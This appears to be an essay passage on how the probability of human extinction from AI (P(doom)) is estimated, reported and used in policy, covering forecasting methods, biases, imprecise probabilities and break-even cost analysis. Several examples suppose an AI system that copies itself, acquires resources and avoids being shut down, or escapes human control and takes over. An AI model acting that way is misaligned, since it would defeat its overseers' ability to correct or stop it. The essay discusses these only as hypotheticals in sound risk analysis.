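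To test the idea, they asked 1,284 people ten questions about events less than four weeks away, such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. They offered a second group the same prize for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third group a lottery with no reward for accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. People rewarded for predicting the panel were almost as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the events. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecasts, they did slightly worse than those rewarded for predicting the events, but still better than the lottery group.

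Karger and colleagues explain how the method could fail. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They win if they all do serious research and say 500 million, but also if they all do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance.

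Someone who has read an obscure article might ignore it too, expecting the other group not to know about it. Large teams make this less of a problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

Bob and Charlie also have no reason to be lazy if everyone knows that Anna always works hard, because they then have to match her. This solution assumes that people who work hard expect to reach the same answer, which is plausible for next month's oil price but not for extinction. After eight weeks of work in the adversarial collaboration, one group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

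The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring also assumes that people's information is right on average. If everyone's information made the risk look ten times too high, they could still predict each other well and be rewarded. Narayanan and Kapoor note that participants in future tournaments can look up the 2022 medians and adjust them slightly, so forecasts could converge even if nobody learned anything new about the danger. Karger and colleagues themselves recommend trusting reciprocal scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict measurable events.

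### Biases in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. AI research attracts people who believe AI can change the world, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear it. They write that a high P(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Publicity probably pushes the figures up further. Beard and colleagues note that the media and policymakers respond well to an estimate from a famous individual, and "more than 10%" makes a better headline than "about 0.1%".

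Beard and colleagues add that estimates might be too high because most assume people will reduce risks only as much as they do now, which leaves out new technology and laws that might help.

Other biases make estimates too low. Beard and colleagues mention Martin Hellman, who openly selected his evidence on nuclear war so as not to seem "alarmist". They also describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts doubted that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still considered it impossible. The experts still did not want him to quote them, because they thought that merely discussing such an event could damage their reputations.

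People who work for AI companies or own shares in them have a financial reason to believe that AI is safe. People also tend to assume that life will go on much as before, which is called normality bias. This assumption is usually right, but it may be one reason so many forecasters underestimated AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to demand restrictions. That may be a fair rule for political debate, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high. Nobody has measured how much any of these biases changes extinction forecasts, so we don't know which way to correct them. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help either, because it cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share.

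### The case for stating numbers anyway

People who refuse to give a number still have beliefs about the risk. According to Scribner, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said that any P(doom) is a wild guess, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison is an estimate too, although we have to guess how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reveal roughly what they believe. They recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. They conclude that people interpret the same number very differently, so turning vague fears into numbers achieves little. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody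 would have known that she meant a 15% chance of doom.

People who put numbers on extinction risk also commit themselves to predictions that others can check. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction by AI at 0.1%, but would raise it to 10% if researchers found by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The probability of that finding, multiplied by 10%, can't be more than her current 0.1%, so she must give the finding at most a 1% chance. If it happens, she has made a bad forecast that anyone can score. She would have committed herself to much less by saying only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that such a finding would worry her.

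Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to build sets of early-warning questions on this principle. Each question should be closely linked to the long-term outcome but only loosely linked to the other questions, so that each answer adds new information. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, because people can build a track record at it. But it is hard to find early signs that would settle the disagreement about extinction. One of the best questions in the adversarial collaboration would have brought a typical pair of opponents only about one percentage point closer. We are likely to learn more from such questions about how soon AI becomes powerful than about what it will do afterwards.

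The unreliability of high estimates doesn't show that the risk is low. If the method behind a 10% estimate turns out to be worthless, that gives us no reason to believe the risk is 0.01%. Rowe and Beard discuss a study that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They argue that such uncertainty should lead policymakers to pay more attention to the risk rather than ignore it, because it could be as high as 7%.

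Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice has the same problem. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim depends on comparing the risk with and without restrictions, but they consider both probabilities impossible to estimate reliably.

However, Rowe and Beard warn that a wrong or overconfident estimate can do more harm than no estimate, especially if it only repeats existing biases.

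### How the methods compare

Some methods of estimating extinction risk are better than others. Beard and colleagues informally rated ten of them for how well they use evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how easy they are for a small research group to use, and how useful the results are:

| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
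| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map the ways a system can fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also allow for links between causes | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
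| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages that give some people more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning and discussion | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method was best in every respect. Even estimates based on data and an explicit model can still differ widely. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would cause a global pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

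Beard and colleagues recommended replacing ordinary surveys about AI with structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. The 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration later used other forms of structured discussion. They produced much better records of why people disagreed but very little agreement, so a better procedure can't make up for missing evidence.

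Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the comparison in 2020. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he summarises three points. The first is that estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe requires studying how severe an event would be. For nuclear war, that probability is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war would be severe enough. Baum found that most of the studies in the review estimated only the chance of the event, so they did not estimate the probability of existential catastrophe as Beard and colleagues had defined it. Estimates for AI have the same gap if they cover the chance of a loss of control but not whether anyone would survive it.

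Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results were the hardest to use, and concluded that good risk analysis always takes a lot of work. Finally, he argued that researchers don't always need to estimate a risk, because an action that reduces it and has no downside is worth taking however large or small the risk is.

In their rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that good methods tend to be harder to use but argued that the field could easily improve on both quality and ease of use. Their original review supports this, citing evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. Yet few of the people who published personal estimates mentioned having done any. Many also left out their reasoning or their degree of uncertainty, which would have taken almost no effort to include. Beard and colleagues think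 the main reason was reputation, because admitting uncertainty makes an estimate seem less credible and explaining the estimate makes mistakes easier to find.

### Choosing between unproven numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has validated these forecasts, though that doesn't mean every estimate is equally good. We can't determine from any existing method or track record whether the true risk of extinction from AI is 2% or 10%, and the second decimal place in the superforecasters' 0.38% doesn't make that figure more trustworthy.

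We can reject some estimates even without a track record to check. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put P(doom) at 99.99%, Scribner reported. If he means doom caused by AGI, that leaves only 0.01% for everything that could prevent it, including the possibility that people never build AGI. Even with the most favourable inputs, the illustrative estimate of a lasting halt was about 2%, which is 200 times as high. We can also reject an estimate of exactly zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence, so someone who starts at zero would stay there whatever evidence they saw.

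Less extreme estimates differ in how easily other people can find their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction, praising the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons but urging policymakers to ignore surveys that report only the combined answers of many researchers. Carlsmith's original estimate and the researcher survey's median are both 5%, but only Carlsmith's lets readers who disagree find the premise they reject, change it and recalculate.

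## Reporting and using an uncertain estimate

Readers can find the weak points in an extinction estimate only if they know what it covers and how the forecaster reached it. These details easily get lost. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten-year limit on Hubinger's forecast. It also changed the forecast from the chance that AI will kill everyone to the chance that it "could".

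### What to report with the number

A useful report states the outcome, the deadline, any conditions, a range, the method and the evidence that would change the estimate. Otherwise readers have to guess what the number means and how it was produced, because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, P(doom) has neither a standard method nor a fixed meaning. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post, says that people confuse the probability their own reasoning supports with the one they settle on after considering everything else, such as the views of people who disagree.

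Suppose a forecaster says only, "My P(doom) is 10%." An invented example shows what a fuller version might contain:

| Detail | Fuller report |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe caused by AI: 10%. Extinction caused by AI, which is part of that: 4% |
| Deadline | The end of 2100 |
| Conditions | None. The figures allow for whatever governments and companies may do about the risk |
| Range | 2% to 30% for existential catastrophe, from trying other inputs that also seem reasonable |
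| Method | 90% chance of AGI, times 25% that AI systems then escape human control, times 45% that people never regain it. All three are personal judgments, with no adjustment for other people's opinions |
| What would change it | If researchers find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, 22%. If they don't, 7% |

Readers can check whether these details agree. The three chances in the method multiply to 10%. The last row implies a 20% chance of the finding, because 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 7% = 10%.

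The range matters because two people can give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence. If a coin has come up heads in half of thousands of tosses, the chance of heads next time is 50%. The chance is also 50% for a coin we have never tossed, if we consider every possible bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the estimate for the familiar coin hardly changes, but Laplace's rule raises the estimate for the unfamiliar one to 11/12, or about 92%. Extinction estimates are more like the estimate for the unfamiliar coin. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why policymakers need to know how much confidence a probability deserves.

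For policy, the most important condition is what people do about the risk. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 10% and think governments are equally likely to impose strict safeguards or not. One thinks the risk is 2% with safeguards and 18% without them, while the other thinks it is 10% either way. Only the first has a reason to support the safeguards. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky asks for "action-conditional doom" and warns that people with the same number may have "wildly different models".

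Even separate estimates for each policy can be misleading. If governments impose safeguards only after a frightening accident, futures with safeguards may be more dangerous than futures without them, just as patients in intensive care are more likely to die than people at home. A forecaster should therefore estimate what would change if a government adopted the policy in present circumstances. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is harder for AI than for asteroids. We can estimate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody intervened, but AI companies always do some work on control because customers want products that do what they ask.

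Forecasters should be equally careful to say whether a change in risk is absolute or relative. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a drop from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the number is about 800,000.

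### Using a set of probabilities

Some philosophers think weak evidence doesn't justify any single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how a set of probabilities, called a "credal committee", can represent one person's beliefs instead. Someone might put the risk from AI between 0.1% and 20% without considering any figure in that range the best. When new evidence arrives, they update every probability in the set by Bayes' theorem.

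A well-known experiment shows the appeal of using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue has less than a 1/3 chance. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue has more than a 1/3 chance. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 can explain them if the person prefers bets with known odds.

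A set can also represent being undecided, which is different from considering two options equally good. If someone thinks two safety projects are exactly equal, making one slightly cheaper should settle the choice. If they are undecided because they know too little about both, a small discount may make no difference.

However, someone still has to decide which probabilities belong in the set. If it includes every probability between 0 and 1, evidence can never narrow it. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises each probability in the set, but the new probabilities still fill the whole range between 0 and 1. To learn anything, we have to exclude some extreme probabilities from the start, which takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a prior.

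### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends another method, which separates randomness from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. We can answer three different questions about the next roll:

- How strong is the evidence for a star? We know of one face in six, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
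- How likely is a star? If the unseen faces are like the ones we have seen, the answer is 1/3. This is the probability.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two faces are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

The same method describes an opinion about AI with a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

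Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Two forecasters who both say 25% could mean very different things:

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

A forecaster with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and to have found three times as much reason to expect safety as catastrophe. A forecaster with the second has evidence in the same ratio but very little of it, so a small amount of new evidence could change the 25% a lot. If the evidence against catastrophe doubled from 0.003 to 0.006, the probability would fall to 14%.

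Lohn uses triplets to reconsider the adversarial collaboration, taking the probability of catastrophe as 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group. The sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have found the case for catastrophe equally weak and disagreed only about the case against it and how much they didn't know. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so we can't tell whether this was true. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ.

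The formula for probability assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. If we instead divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety, the second triplet would give 50%, not 25%. Combining opinions creates further problems. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence in safety, their combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

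Plausibility also can't be used to rank dangers, because it is close to 100% for anything that nobody has evidence against, including an alien invasion. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are worth asking even if nobody does the mathematics afterwards.

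### Deciding without an exact probability

One objection to ranges and triplets is that a decision still forces a trade-off. When a government decides whether to pay for a safety measure, it acts as if the risk were either above or below the level that would justify the cost.

Adam Elga made a sharper objection to imprecise probabilities. Suppose your probability for some claim is anywhere from 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets in turn. On the first, you win $15 if the claim is false and lose $10 if it is true. The second reverses these outcomes. Some probabilities in your range give the first bet an expected loss, and others give the second an expected loss, so you seem free to refuse both. Yet accepting both would earn you $5 whatever happened, and anyone with a single probability would accept at least one. Chandler replies that Elga's principle of rationality is too strong, and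 that at least one version of the imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker principle. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can also avoid the problem by considering them together.

The practical reply to the objection about trade-offs is that a decision often requires less than an exact probability. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. Count the loss as 8 billion lives worth $1 million each. If the risk is r, the expected benefit is

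r × 1/10 × 8 billion × $1 million = r × $800 trillion

The measure breaks even when this equals $100 billion, at a risk of 0.0125%. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. At those figures the measure is worth about $3 trillion and $24 trillion, so both groups should support it. Resolving their disagreement would make no difference to this decision. It would matter for some more expensive measures:

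| Cost of removing a tenth of the risk | Break-even risk | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Yes | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | No | Yes |
| $100 trillion | 12.5% | No | No |

Sometimes another input matters more than P(doom). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two countries not to race for advanced AI. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and P(doom) is 10%, a country gains by breaking the agreement only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. Halving P(doom) to 5% lowers that threshold only to 70%. By the same calculation, the threshold would fall to 56% if P(doom) stayed at 10% but winning were worth twice as much as cooperating.

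A person whose range spans the break-even point needs a rule for choosing. If the range is 0.01% to 10%, the $100 billion measure is worth $80 billion at the bottom and $80 trillion at the top. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a rule called maximality, under which we prefer one option only if it is better at every probability in the range. Neither option is better throughout this range, so either choice is acceptable. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) compares maximality with stricter rules. Under maximin, we choose the option with the better worst-case expected result. That favours the measure, because at 10% it reduces the expected loss from $800 trillion to about $720 trillion. Under maximax, we compare the best-case expected results and reject the measure, because at 0.01% it increases the total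 from $800 billion to $820 billion.

Anyone whose range includes the break-even point therefore still faces the trade-off, which now depends on which decision rule they choose. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

### What the break-even point leaves out

The 0.0125% figure assumes that the measure will certainly remove a tenth of the risk, but models of the measure's effect can be wrong, just as models of the risk can. If the measure has a 1 in 20 chance of removing a tenth of the risk and otherwise does nothing, the break-even risk rises to 0.25%. With a 1 in 100 chance, it rises to 1.25%, and the superforecasters and AI experts no longer agree on whether the measure is worthwhile.

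The measure might also make things worse. For example, a country that slowed its own AI companies might let a less careful rival take the lead. If the measure has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, it removes a fiftieth of the risk on average, and the break-even risk is 0.0625%. If the two chances are equal, the average benefit is zero and the measure isn't worth buying at any level of risk, because a higher P(doom) increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

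Other harms don't depend on the extinction risk. If a restriction delayed medical discoveries that would have saved a million people, counting those deaths at the same value per life would add $1 trillion to its cost, and the break-even risk would rise to about 0.14%. If $100 billion could instead save people from other dangers at $100,000 each, it would save a million lives. The AI measure would save more on average only if the risk were above 0.125%, ten times the original break-even point.

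These sums count only people alive today, but some people also count everyone who might ever be born. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, each worth $1 million, reducing the risk by one in a billion would be worth $100 billion. Nobody can tell whether a measure lowers the risk by one in a billion, raises it by that much or does nothing, so supporters could justify almost any proposal this way.

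Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the reward would be infinite. The comparison is fair when the reduction in risk is too small to support with evidence. It doesn't fit the $100 billion measure at a risk of 0.38%, because the reduction is then about 1 in 2,600, people often pay to avoid dangers of that size, and the calculation excludes future generations.

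But Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the calculation at ordinary probabilities. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify enormous spending or a halt to AI development, and they think it would be "incredibly unwise" to take such steps on so little evidence. Their objection applies most strongly to the expensive measures in the table, for which a government would have to rely on a particular estimate.

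### Numbers in public policy

The remaining dispute is about what a government may do when its citizens disagree about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments must be able to justify restrictions to sceptics, and they are especially concerned about policies that burden some people more than others. For example, stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can use and modify would hurt the people who benefit from these open models, in order to guard against a speculative danger.

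This is a strong reason to demand better evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But doing nothing also affects people who haven't agreed to it, because if the danger is real, everyone bears it, including people who never use AI. Sceptics can reasonably reject an estimate of 10%, and worried people one of 0.01%, so to settle the matter we have to decide who must prove their case. Governments usually expect a company building a dam to show that the dam is safe, without waiting for the people downstream to prove that it will burst.

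Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Requiring companies to report serious AI accidents might be one, since today's systems cause accidents too. A reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. That is a sensible addition, because a policy can be useful at every level of risk and still be far too weak if the risk is high. In practice, their test also lets whoever has the lowest estimate block a policy. It would exclude the $100 billion measure unless the measure had other benefits, even though the measure would be worth about $3 trillion at the superforecasters' median.

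*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* takes a precautionary view, arguing that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology we can't be confident of surviving warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. That 1% is the chance of developing the technology, not the chance of extinction. If the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk would be 0.1%, still eight times the original break-even point. This is a good argument for research, which is cheap and could narrow the estimates. It is less useful for choosing between stronger measures, because some might increase the danger and the post doesn't specify exactly what form they should take.

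Many people oppose strong measures for reasons other than the numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, traces part of the dispute to different standards of evidence and views on whether precaution is premature or overdue. It counted five speakers who thought that other catastrophic threats, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, outweighed the existential risk from AI. Four thought that fear of doom led to harmful restrictions or crowded out real concerns, and only two thought that giving doom a probability was invalid. The counts are small, but they suggest that a better estimate of P(doom) wouldn't satisfy everyone. To argue that doom crowds out real concerns, Shendruk cites the AI Incident Database, which has recorded more than 1,600 alleged harms or near misses, including frauds that used AI-generated videos. Gold accepts that researchers should warn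 the public about serious risks but thinks they can explain what might go wrong without giving a percentage.

Harford asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. He doubts that the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin serious discussions about regulating AI or preventing it from killing everyone. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Harford tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider what form it would take. Their figures could have been exactly right and still left the company unprepared for laptops and game consoles.

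Two people who both put the probability of extinction by AI at 10% will want different protections if one expects an AI system to release a pathogen and the other expects machines to gradually take over the farmland. Exchanging numbers can still quickly show that two people disagree by a factor of a thousand. In a policy discussion, though, it would be more useful to ask which measures each person supports and how low the risk would have to be before they withdrew their support.
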